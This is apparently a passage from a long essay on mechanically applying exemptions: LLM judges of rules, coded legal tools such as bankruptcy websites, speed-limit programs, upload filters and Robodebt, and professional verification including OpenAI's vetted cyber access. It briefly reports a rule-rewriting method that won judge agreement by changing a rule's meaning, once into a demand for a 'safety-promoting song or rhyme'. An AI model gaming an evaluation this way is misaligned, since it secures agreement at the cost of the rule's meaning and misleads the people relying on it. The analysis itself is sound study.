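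The other remedy that He and colleagues tried was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and the team looked for ones that would lead a single judge model to the same verdict under all twelve instructions. For the five rules they selected, average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

That is a large effect, but it shows only that one model's verdicts depended less on the reading instruction under the new wording. Five different models might still disagree about that wording. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among the most sensitive to reading instructions, yet the panel mostly agreed about them, while the equality rule was less sensitive but divided the panel. He and colleagues didn't rewrite any of the five rules that divided the panel most.

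Rewriting a rule can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One rewriting method turned the rule on minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand that every response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Nearly all of the seven people who reviewed the rewritten rules thought the meaning had changed substantially. Most of them accepted a subtler change, from a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture to a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, meets the new duty but arguably not the old one.

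A hospital would get agreement about case C in the same way if it replaced "informed consent" with "a signed form on file".

### Rewording the question

The same model can also give different answers when someone rewords the question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* reports that in Newsom's trampoline example, some prompts produced an unqualified yes and others produced the opposite answer with a tidy explanation. A judge who asked only once would see a confident answer and not know that another wording could reverse it. Grimmelman and colleagues re-examined supporters' published examples of the method and found the results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

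However, some rewordings should change the outcome. Suppose one prompt for case C contains the question "Has anyone shown that her consent was informed?" and another contains "Has anyone shown that it was not?" A careful lawyer could answer no to both. Given that answer, a system built on the first question would refuse access, while one built on the second would grant it. The two prompts place the burden of proof differently, so a fair test of stability has to vary the wording without shifting the burden.

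A hospital could run such a test on every request. For example, it could put each request to the model in ten equivalent wordings, act on the answer if all ten agree, and otherwise refer the request to a person. This might well catch case C. It would do little for case B if the only evidence of treatment were the doctor's own word, because the model is likely to give the same wrong answer to all ten wordings of a misleading record.

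### Agreement with competent people

A model could pass every stability test and still be wrong. Grimmelman and colleagues imagine someone trying to find the sun's temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. However large and careful the survey, it would measure only what those people believe. Similarly, a model's stable answer about "landscaping" is evidence of ordinary meaning only if it matches how people use the word.

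*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions of legal interpretation with a dataset of people's answers. The correlation was moderate at best, which the paper concludes is too weak for the stakes involved. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, similarly asks whether AI can predict if ordinary people would judge someone's conduct reasonable.

In *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) tested a system in which people write the rule as a logical formula, the language model's only task is to decide which of the formula's terms the facts satisfy, and a conventional logic program draws the conclusion. They tested it on hearsay, which in American law is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In one example, a police officer asked Martin whether he had punched James, and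 Martin smiled and nodded. The model has to classify the nod as a statement before the logic program can use it.

The test used about 95 cases with known answers. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, got 79 per cent right when it saw only a few worked examples. It got 94 per cent right with the divided arrangement, in which it also had to choose between opposites such as "in court" and "out of court". The same arrangement lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from 80 to 63 per cent. Claude identified every real instance of hearsay, but nearly half of the cases it labelled hearsay were not. If hearsay had been an exemption condition, the system would have granted every deserving request and almost as many undeserving ones. A hospital that adopted this arrangement would have to test it again whenever it changed models.

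Competent people also disagree with one another, so a comparison depends on which people the researchers choose. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

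They later ran a similar comparison between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that they occasionally made factual or legal errors.

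A newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the war crimes result shows that human judges are either fallible or wise. Posner has doubts about how the model decides. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

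When a system applies exemption conditions, whether it should ignore a moving fact depends on why the fact is moving. The doctor in case B may have a touching story about his lonely neighbour, and the system should ignore it. The clerk's reason in case E is different because it concerns the purpose of the access rule. Posner and Saran varied sympathy, so their results don't show whether a model would recognise her reason. A perfect score also requires a correct answer, and case C may not have one that all competent people accept.

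GPT-5 is the most recent model named in any of these tests. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they won't necessarily agree with each other more often. If the panel split over the equality rule because each model consistently interpreted it in its own way, greater ability alone would not remove the disagreement.

### Who is entitled to decide

Even a model that matched the best judges would lack their authority, for reasons Avery and Hildebrandt have given. Many researchers who study language models in court would keep a human judge in charge. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility.

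Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inevitably shape commercial models, which makes them unreliable guides to what words mean. If a hospital relied on such a model, an updated version might apply "informed" more loosely than the old one, and patients would lose some protection even though nobody at the hospital had changed or even discussed the rule. The hospital could keep using the old version for a while, or rerun a fixed set of test cases before each update, but it still would not control how the developer trains the model.

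### Imitated judgement

Grimmelman and colleagues also object that a model's output is only a "simulacrum of interpretation". People accept a judge's opinion, they argue, because it sets out a principled path from the legal materials to the conclusion. A model can produce text that looks like such an opinion without following such a path. The experiments show that legal prose can be persuasive without sound reasoning behind it, yet supporters infer such reasoning from a persuasive opinion.

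The usual reply is that only performance matters. If a system opens and closes the right files, patients have no reason to care whether it understands anything. The newsletter writer benrinker adds that lawyers should be careful about claiming that AI merely rearranges what others have written, since that also sounds like a description of their own profession.

The reply is right about cases in which someone has already checked the answers. But a hospital also needs to know how the system will handle future requests unlike any in the test, and how it reaches its answers is evidence about that. Suppose a nurse knows that sedation matters because a drowsy patient can't take in what she is agreeing to. The nurse will probably recognise the same problem when the notes mention an unfamiliar drug or a recent seizure. A system that only linked the word "sedated" with refusal would miss both. If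 the system is only imitating understanding, it should therefore fail in particular ways, and a hospital can test for these failures by changing the drug, removing the word "sedated" or describing the drowsiness in other terms.

Asking the model for its reasons is a weaker test because, as Posner warned in his lecture, those reasons may not be what produced its decision. If the model cites the sedative when it refuses the request in case C, the hospital can delete the sedative from the notes and run the request again. If the model still refuses and nothing else counts against the request, the sedative was not the reason. People also misreport their reasons, but a clerk can't repeat a decision with one fact removed and no memory of her first attempt.

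These tests require answers that competent people accept. When experts disagree, as they may about how much the sedated patient had to understand, a hospital has no answer key to score the model against. It can still check whether the model identified the considerations the experts raise, but someone then has to choose between them. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, observe that a judge has to rule even when the law has a gap. They conclude that current techniques solve some narrow problems but not those that require discretion, such as applying a clause about "reasonableness". They base this conclusion on what legal reasoning demands and didn't test any systems.

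Linna and Linna also point out that training a model on legal texts doesn't help it determine where a person was at a given time. A model might interpret "treating" as the best lawyers do and still open the neighbour's file in case B, if the doctor writes that he is treating his neighbour and nothing else in the input contradicts him. It would also open the file if the person typing had never been a doctor but made the same claim.

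## What changes when an exemption is written as code

Most software that applies exemptions follows rules written by a person rather than using a language model. That person reads a statute or policy and decides how to express it in code. The software's makers usually regard the result as the original exemption in another notation, while critics see a new exemption, written by a programmer, that only resembles the original.

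When the code and the written wording of an exemption differ, the outcome depends on which one prevails. Contracts on the Ethereum blockchain popularised the principle that "code is law". *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains that the code prevails in a dispute under this principle, so even a programming mistake counts as part of the deal. The coded exemption is then the only one that applies. With a statute, the words prevail, and a taxpayer can go to court if the tax office's program uses the wrong rate. Code therefore reproduces a statutory exemption only if it exempts the same people as the statute, including people nobody thought of when testing it.

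This standard is hard to apply to a term such as "informed consent", because the law hasn't settled who is exempt in every case. A program still has to return an answer. Even if its answers match every case the courts have decided, it also gives answers for cases they haven't reached, and to that extent its author has added to the law.

### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy exemption

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched fifteen teams turn a short extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a website for debtors. Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but section 523(a) lists exceptions. The extract covered the exceptions for debts from fraud, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student debt. Student debt survives "unless" keeping it would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and her dependents. The hardship clause is an exemption from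 an exception, much like the nested conditions that caused problems in the British Nationality Act.

Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional experience. Each tool had to ask a user about her situation and predict whether the section applied to her.

Part of the task needed no judgement about hardship. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so a user who owes both child support and a student loan should learn that the first debt survives and the second might not. Only two of the fifteen tools got this right, one built by a pair of computer scientists and the other by a mixed team. Some tools stopped asking about other debts once the user reported owing child support. Several teams thought the section let fraudsters escape their debts by enrolling as students, which one participant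 said didn't seem right but seemed to be what the text said.

The mixed teams made similar mistakes for a different reason. Several of the law students explained the structure correctly in conversation but gave their partners outlines or flowcharts with gaps, which the partners treated as complete. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. Surden's thesis that software suits determinate law may still be right about which laws to encode, but a determinate law evidently doesn't guarantee a correct program.

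"Undue hardship" was harder. American courts have two main tests for it. Under the *Brunner* test, which most federal appeals courts follow, the debtor must prove that she couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. The other test is more lenient and lets the judge weigh all the circumstances. The teams dealt with the phrase as follows:

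| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the phrase for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped the exemption | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The six tools in the first row kept the statute's wording but still changed the exemption. A judge applying "undue hardship" knows how other judges have applied it, but a debtor using one of these tools has probably never heard of the *Brunner* test. Three of the teams had come across the test during their research and left it out. If a debtor wrongly decides that her hardship isn't "undue", the tool will report that bankruptcy won't discharge her loan, and she may never ask a court.

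The definition in the second row came from the Americans with Disabilities Act, where "undue hardship" concerns an employer's burden in accommodating a disabled worker. The team in the third row did not ask about hardship, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. None of the nine teams recognised that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous.

All the mixed teams did recognise it, and five made the exemption stricter because they thought a computer needs sharp categories. One law student told his partner that users wouldn't understand the vaguer wording and that "we won't be able to code it". Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with a reference to the federal poverty line, then about $30,000 a year for a household of four, although courts have often cancelled the loans of debtors who weren't in poverty. Another tool asked whether the debtor would be unable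 to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities. Judges have been more lenient, allowing debtors small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

The need for a number doesn't explain why the number was so low, since twice the poverty line is just as easy to compute. Escher and colleagues suggest that drafters who make a vague standard precise may tend to remove its leniency, and they call for research on other laws to find out.

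Their study is too small to settle this. The participants were mostly students, each team worked for a single session of less than five hours, and everyone coded the same extract. Six mixed teams are also too few to conclude that lawyers don't help. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to commercial products such as TurboTax, which their makers have had years to refine. The conditions were closer to those of a legal charity or a weekend hackathon, which also produce tools that the public uses.

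Still, the participants' confidence is worrying, because none of them recognised the errors in their tools. When the researchers asked whether court clerks without legal training could use the software to decide real cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes and none of the six law students did. Two of the computer scientists who said no had discussed the law at length with their partners, and one of the two was on the mixed team that got the structure right.

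### One commute, 52 programs

A speed limit contains no term as vague as "undue hardship", but programmers can still code it differently. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti gave 52 programmers sensor readings of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit.

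Suppose a car travels two miles an hour over the limit for ten seconds and a sensor takes one reading a second. One program issues ten tickets, one for each reading. Another treats the ten seconds as a single offence and issues one. A third ignores any excess below five miles an hour and issues none. All three use the same data, make no arithmetic errors and would give the same result if run again, but each mechanically applies a different rule.

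The third program contains an exemption that nobody enacted. Police officers rarely stop a driver for going two miles an hour over the limit, and a programmer has to decide whether that habit is part of the rule. The recorded car drifted over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, which is a good reason for some tolerance. Red-light cameras have a similar allowance and often ignore a car that enters the junction in the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds after the light changes (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*).

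One group of programmers had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had both checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Shay and her co-authors found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. One would expect this if the lawyer and the computer scientist had made most of the choices in advance and overlooked a few.

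Most of the variation therefore came from unanswered questions about the rule, and a better specification can answer many of them. A defender of coding could fairly say that the experiment shows the effects of poor drafting, since the programmers were students without legal training and their instructions partly determined how strict they would be. But whoever writes a specification still has to decide how much speeding to excuse. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the paper's presentation, concludes that such decisions need someone with actual authority to make rules, and that governments should hesitate to leave them to contractors.

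The report also mentions that the programmers were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

Hartzog and colleagues later argued that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. They think a government that automates one part of enforcement should preserve some human discretion elsewhere in the process. That discretion would protect the driver on the hill, but it also lets officers excuse people they like and ticket people they don't. A coded allowance of five miles an hour gives everyone the same leniency. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well officers have used their discretion, which the experiment didn't measure.

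Experienced coders also translate the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which three of them translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a logic for duties and exceptions. They worked independently at first. In the second phase, between 30 and 56 per cent of their terms matched fully, and 85 per cent matched in meaning. Of whole rules, 10 to 30 per cent matched fully, and 26 to 53 per cent matched in meaning. Rules that look different can still give the same answers, so these figures don't show how often the three versions would have decided a case differently.

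### Fifteen seconds of film

The law students in the bankruptcy study arrived at their proxy in an afternoon, but institutions sometimes adopt one openly and after long argument. *Inside Baseball* (2026) studies the automated system that determines whether a pitch is a strike, and finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it. The rule book defines the top and bottom of the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, waist and knees as he prepares to swing. The American major leagues' system sets them at fixed percentages of his height, which is easier to measure and which he can't alter by crouching.

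Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms such as YouTube liable for users' uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. In practice, a platform with millions of uploads needs automatic filters to do this. But under the same article, users must remain free to quote, criticise, review, caricature and parody. A filter can detect part of a song in an upload, but it can't easily determine whether the upload is a parody, which under EU law must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery.

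Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. In its 2022 judgment in case C-401/19, the Court upheld the duty but read it narrowly. A filter that doesn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so might block lawful uploads, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also can't require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful. The directive gives users a complaint procedure with human review, but the Court treated this as an additional safeguard, so a platform can't block every possible parody and rely on users to complain.

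Germany had already tried to turn these requirements into something a filter could check. Its 2021 Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Content Sharing Service Providers presumes that certain short extracts are lawful. The limits are:

- *Film or video:* 15 seconds
- *Sound recordings:* 15 seconds
- *Text:* 160 characters
- *Photographs and graphics:* 125 kilobytes

The upload must also combine the original work with other content and use less than half of that work, though it may use a whole picture. The user must make no more than insignificant income from the upload. A filter can check the length and file size exactly, but the other conditions are more open to dispute.

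A user whose extract is too long can mark it as legally permitted, for example as a quotation, and the presumption then covers it too if the other conditions hold. The platform must leave a presumptively lawful upload online unless a rightholder complains and wins. Impartial people must decide the complaint within a week. But if a trusted rightholder declares, after a person has checked the upload, that the presumption is wrong and that the upload is seriously harming the work's commercial exploitation, the platform must block it at once until the complaint is decided.

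The 15-second limit doesn't define quotation or parody. A fan who posts 14 seconds of a film's last scene with a cheerful caption may meet all the conditions without quoting or parodying anything, while a critic may need 20 seconds to show how a scene works. The fan initially benefits from the presumption, but the rightholder can rebut it. The critic can get the same protection by marking her clip. The German legislature used the limit to decide how an upload is treated until someone examines it, and left the legal exemption unchanged. In the bankruptcy tools, by contrast, the poverty line replaced the courts' test.

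Evidence on how well such arrangements work is limited. YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report covers the first half of 2021, when rightholders made over 700 million claims through its automatic matching system. Users disputed fewer than one in a hundred, and about 60 per cent of those disputes, involving more than two million claims, ended in the user's favour. That percentage doesn't measure how often the system was wrong, because many users never dispute a claim and users win some disputes only because the claimant fails to reply in time. The figures are also worldwide and predate the German Act. Assessing the German limits would require checking random samples of both the short extracts and the longer uploads that the filters blocked.

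### What a proxy gains and loses

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer explains why any rule will sometimes fail its own purpose. A restaurant owner bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a shouting child. If the waiter could ignore the rule whenever it didn't serve the owner's purpose, he would be applying the purpose, and the word "dogs" would have no effect on whom he admitted.

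An exemption set at the poverty line is under-inclusive because it excludes a family of four that earns $34,000 and spends $9,000 of it on a sick child's treatment. It is also over-inclusive because it covers a medical graduate who earned nothing this year but starts a well-paid job next month. The *Brunner* test would handle both cases better, since a court applying it considers what the debtor must spend and whether her difficulties will last.

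A program that uses the line still lets a debtor work out the answer before she files for bankruptcy. She needn't hire a lawyer to prove hardship or depend on whether the judge approves of her spending on pets. Two people with the same income and household will get the same result. These benefits matter most to people who can't afford to argue their case, and some of them might be better off with a fairly generous line than with a sensitive test they never get to use.

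Schauer also describes rules as a way of allocating power. A ban on dogs takes the decision about the quiet dog away from the waiter and gives it to the owner. This argument supports the German limits, because a legislature adopted them and can change them, but not the poverty line in the students' tools. Congress left "undue hardship" undefined, and the courts developed their tests over decades. A law student who substitutes an income threshold takes the decision away from the judge without the authority to do so.

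Coding an exemption can also add a second layer of error. "Undue hardship" is Congress's attempt to identify borrowers who deserve relief without inviting others to abuse bankruptcy, and it may sometimes fail. A program that uses the poverty line to test for undue hardship will add the line's errors to any in the phrase. Someone who checks the program only against the phrase will miss the phrase's own errors, but checking it only against Congress's purpose might excuse a coder for departing from the statute whenever she thought she had a better idea.

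### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated each person's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The law didn't allow this, because benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the scheme's software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. It would then send her a demand for repayment.

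The arithmetic was correct, and the annual figure might have been too. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. The government normally had to show that a person owed it money, but under the scheme recipients had to find old payslips to show that they didn't.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone couldn't establish such a debt, and it later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 a royal commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation, so the problem was not a lack of legal advice. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. According to that research, the developers could have followed standards that lawyers and officials had proposed to them.

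Robodebt doesn't show that income rules are impossible to code. A program that used fortnightly payslips would have applied the same legal test mechanically, though it would have cost more. The officials chose cheaper data and kept using it after people had told them it was the wrong data.

### Who checks the drafting

Writing an exemption as code does not usually remove the need for judgement. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* says that translation into code "does not solve the problem but moves it into another dimension". In the German Act, for example, legislators decided how much of a film people may use before anyone has looked at the upload, and filters can now apply that limit without further judgement.

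Some of the bankruptcy tools left out the judge's judgement without anyone exercising judgement in its place. The computer scientist dropped the hardship exemption without deciding that hardship should be irrelevant, and the teams who used disability law didn't weigh it against *Brunner*, because they hadn't noticed that there was anything to decide. The same may be true of a programmer who issues one ticket per sensor reading because the data came in that form.

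A reviewer might catch such mistakes. *Eiger* (2022) presents a system for coding regulations and reports that a reviewer of coded rules for the EU's carbon border levy had "high confidence that the legal text is faithfully implemented". This confidence seems to have come mainly from reading the code, since the reviewers' comments also include a wish to see its output for some dummy data. One comment recommends keeping the legal text beside the code to help readers follow the reversed order of rule and exceptions, which Catala was designed to avoid.

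In a harder test, Merigoux and colleagues gave French lawyers a two-hour crash course in Catala, then asked whether they could certify that code for a piece of American tax law did exactly what the law said. The researchers had planted a bug in the code. Seven lawyers eventually said yes, and only two of them had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging, and it is impressive that any lawyer found a bug in code for a foreign country's tax law after two hours of training, but the other five vouched for code that was wrong.

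Testing catches omissions more easily than misreadings of the law. A tester who invents a debtor with both child support and a student loan will quickly notice if the tool leaves out the loan. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) warns that code can pass every test and still differ in meaning from the statute, especially where provisions are deeply nested or depend on context. A tester also needs to know the right answers. If she shares the programmer's mistaken belief that hardship means living below the poverty line, the tool will pass. In half of the mixed teams in the bankruptcy study, the law student took no part in testing, so the person who knew the law never checked how the program applied it.

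Official approval doesn't guarantee that software applies the law correctly either. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes a case in New South Wales where the law was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counts as the "last" when several candidates win at the same time, and the official specification contradicted itself on the point. The certified vote-counting software used the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

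Only a court can give an authoritative answer about what a statute means, and it normally does so after someone brings a case, so it is important for people to know which choices a coder has made. The paper on the speed-limit experiment proposed a body to set standards for automated enforcement and called for the code to be open to inspection. Published code would help lawyers and journalists more than it would help most debtors, who won't read it. A tool could also state in its answer the test it uses in place of the legal standard: "This tool treats you as facing undue hardship only if your income is below the poverty line, which is stricter than many courts." A debtor who reads that knows she has something to ask a lawyer about, while one who is told only that her loan can't be cancelled has no reason to suspect that a judge might disagree.

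## Whether professional status can be checked mechanically

An exemption for "verified professionals" depends on more than whether a person's name is on an official list. Official bodies keep lists of doctors, nurses and pharmacists that a program can search quickly, which makes professional status seem much easier to code than undue hardship.

Suppose an AI service explains how to switch a patient from one strong painkiller to another only if the person asking is a verified professional. Someone signs in as Dr Amara Lewis and asks. The exemption covers her only if five separate claims are true:

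| Claim | Record that could settle it | How the record fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person typing is Amara Lewis | An identity document, then a login key tied to her account | She lends the key, or someone steals her identity |
| Amara Lewis is registered | The register of the body that licenses doctors | The service searches a different list, or finds another Amara Lewis |
| Her registration is in force | Her status in that register today | The service relies on an old copy |
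| What she is doing lies within its scope | Her licence category and the rules attached to it | Some limits depend on her training or on the patient |
| She is acting for a professional purpose | None, though her notes and past conduct are evidence | The same entries fit a proper purpose and an improper one |

Software can fully settle the two claims about registration if it searches the right register at the right time. A regulator can suspend a doctor overnight, so if the service checks the register only every 90 days, a suspended doctor keeps her access for 45 days on average. Checking at every request would require more lookups but no judgement.

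A program can partly check whether doctors are acting within their professional scope. American doctors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe controlled drugs, so a program can compare a drug's legal category with the categories in a doctor's registration. But doctors must also stay within their competence, and a dermatologist who hasn't treated severe pain for twenty years may hold the same registration as a pain specialist. A register also doesn't show whether the patient is under the doctor's care, which was the difficulty for the doctor in case B.

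### What a provider number proves

The National Provider Identifier (NPI) is a ten-digit number that identifies health care providers in the United States. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, assigns the numbers and publishes them in a searchable registry. A programmer who wants a quick test of whether someone is a doctor might well choose the NPI because it is official, nationwide and free to look up.

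Having a National Provider Identifier (NPI) is the wrong test of professional status. CMS's *NPI Fact Sheet* (2024) states that an NPI does not ensure that a provider is licensed or credentialed. The number exists so that insurers can tell providers apart when they pay bills. According to CMS's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System*, the registry's software compares individual providers' social security numbers with government records, looks for providers who have died, and standardises addresses against the postal database. These checks help to show that a provider is a real, living person with a real address, but not that she may practise medicine.

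Because the registry is also public, anyone can look up Dr Lewis's number and type it in, so entering the number is no evidence that someone is Dr Lewis.

*Improvements Needed to Ensure Provider Enumeration and Medicare Enrollment Data Are Accurate* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that inspectors asked a random sample of providers to check their own registry entries and found a mistake in 48 per cent. Most of the mistakes were in addresses. About 4 per cent of the entries had a wrong main licence, and none had a wrong name or NPI. The registry was therefore good at telling providers apart, which is its purpose, but less reliable about licences. The contractor's staff said the social security number was the only item anyone verified.

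The inspectors also compared the registry with the database that CMS uses to enrol providers in Medicare. Licence numbers differed in 42 per cent of the records that appeared in both. A mismatch doesn't prove that either number is false, because a doctor with licences in two states may have given a different one to each database. The findings are also old, and current practice may be better, since a privacy assessment by HHS, CMS's parent department, mentions wider database checks, including licensure.

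A service can avoid most of these problems by searching the registers of the state boards that issue medical licences. These registers show whether someone is currently licensed, so the service does not need to infer this from a National Provider Identifier (NPI).

### Registered doctors without a proper purpose

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, who held licences to prescribe controlled drugs. The federal drug statute makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to knowingly or intentionally dispense such drugs. Registered doctors may dispense them by prescription, but under a regulation, a prescription is authorised only if the doctor issues it for "a legitimate medical purpose" and in the usual course of professional practice. Nobody disputed that the two doctors were registered, but prosecutors argued that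 their prescriptions fell outside the exception, and juries convicted them both.

The Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" applies to the lack of authorisation as well as to the dispensing. Once a defendant has produced evidence that he was authorised, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting in an unauthorised manner, or intended to. The Court didn't decide whether Ruan's or Kahn's prescriptions had a legitimate purpose, and sent both cases back to the appeals courts.

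Justice Alito agreed with sending the cases back, but he regarded authorisation as a defence that the doctor must prove. The judges therefore disagreed about who bears the burden of proof under this "except" clause.

A program that checked only registration would have treated every one of these prescriptions as exempt. Better records would have helped, since many identical prescriptions, or cash payments without an examination, would be evidence of an improper purpose. The Court said that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief is by objective standards, the more readily a jury may find that he knew he was unauthorised. But someone still has to decide what the evidence shows, because an unusual number of prescriptions might come from a criminal or from the only pain specialist in a poor county.

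*Ruan* shows that, under a real exemption, a doctor whose registration nobody questions can still lack a proper purpose. It doesn't establish how sure a service that controls access should be about purpose, because the service decides before anything has happened and can refuse on much weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to imprison someone.

Under the same American regulation, a pharmacist who fills a prescription shares responsibility for ensuring that it is proper, so she must do more than confirm that the doctor is registered before dispensing the drugs.

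### Trusted access for security researchers

AI companies now run their own exemptions. A model that can find a weakness in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief break in, so OpenAI makes its models refuse some security requests from the general public. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes those refusals for people and organisations it has approved.

The exemption has changed quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI offered three levels built around one model, GPT-5.5. In August the company introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. By the end of November, OpenAI described the levels as follows:

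- *Standard:* ordinary safeguards, for tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws.
- *Daybreak Blue:* fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware.
- *Daybreak Red:* fewer refusals on more models, including the newest, and access to specialised security models, for advanced work such as authorised attacks that test a system's defences.

With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. Even approval for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model announced on 5 November. An organisation needs separate approval for that model.

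OpenAI requires an individual who wants Blue to have a paid plan and at least two secure ways of signing in. One must be a hardware key, a small physical device that stores a secret code and proves at login that it holds the code without revealing it. She must then verify her identity.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that the identity step includes a government document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the user's device. It also reported that existing members had until 1 September to obtain a hardware key, but OpenAI later moved the deadline to 1 October.

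Completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An approved user may then work only on systems that she owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The programme therefore mixes mechanical checks with other kinds of decision:

| Part of the programme | Is it mechanical? |
|---|---|
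| Paid plan, sign-in methods and hardware key | Yes |
| Minimum age of 18 | Yes, once someone or something has accepted the document |
| Identity | Partly, because signals such as device health are only evidence |
| Suitability for Blue or Red | No, OpenAI weighs several factors |
| Whether a later request comes from an approved account | Yes |
| Permission to test a particular system | Only if someone has recorded the permission in a checkable form |
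| Whether a request is defensive | No, the safeguards have to classify it |

Software can check the hardware requirement exactly. When a user adds a key, the key supplies signed information about its model, which the software verifies. OpenAI names two models that don't qualify. A user who removes her only qualifying key can lose her approval even though her identity is still verified and her work hasn't changed.

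Security research has no equivalent of a medical board, so OpenAI has no official register to search. It makes its own list by approving people. Deciding whom to approve takes judgement, but a program can then check whether an account has Blue access as easily as it can check a doctor's licence.

Permission to test a system is harder to turn into a record. A company could give OpenAI a list of network addresses that a researcher may attack, and a program could block everything else. But the list wouldn't show that the researcher may look for weaknesses but not copy customers' data, and it might include a server that belongs to a supplier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training may keep the model away from other systems, but it doesn't show that the researcher had permission to set that scope.

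Approved users can still have requests refused, for example if a request seems abusive or too ambiguous to complete safely. If OpenAI rejects someone's verification, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. The company has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue users and invited them to reapply. Hildebrandt's concern about decisions that people can't contest applies even to the mechanical steps.

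### Medical and biological schemes

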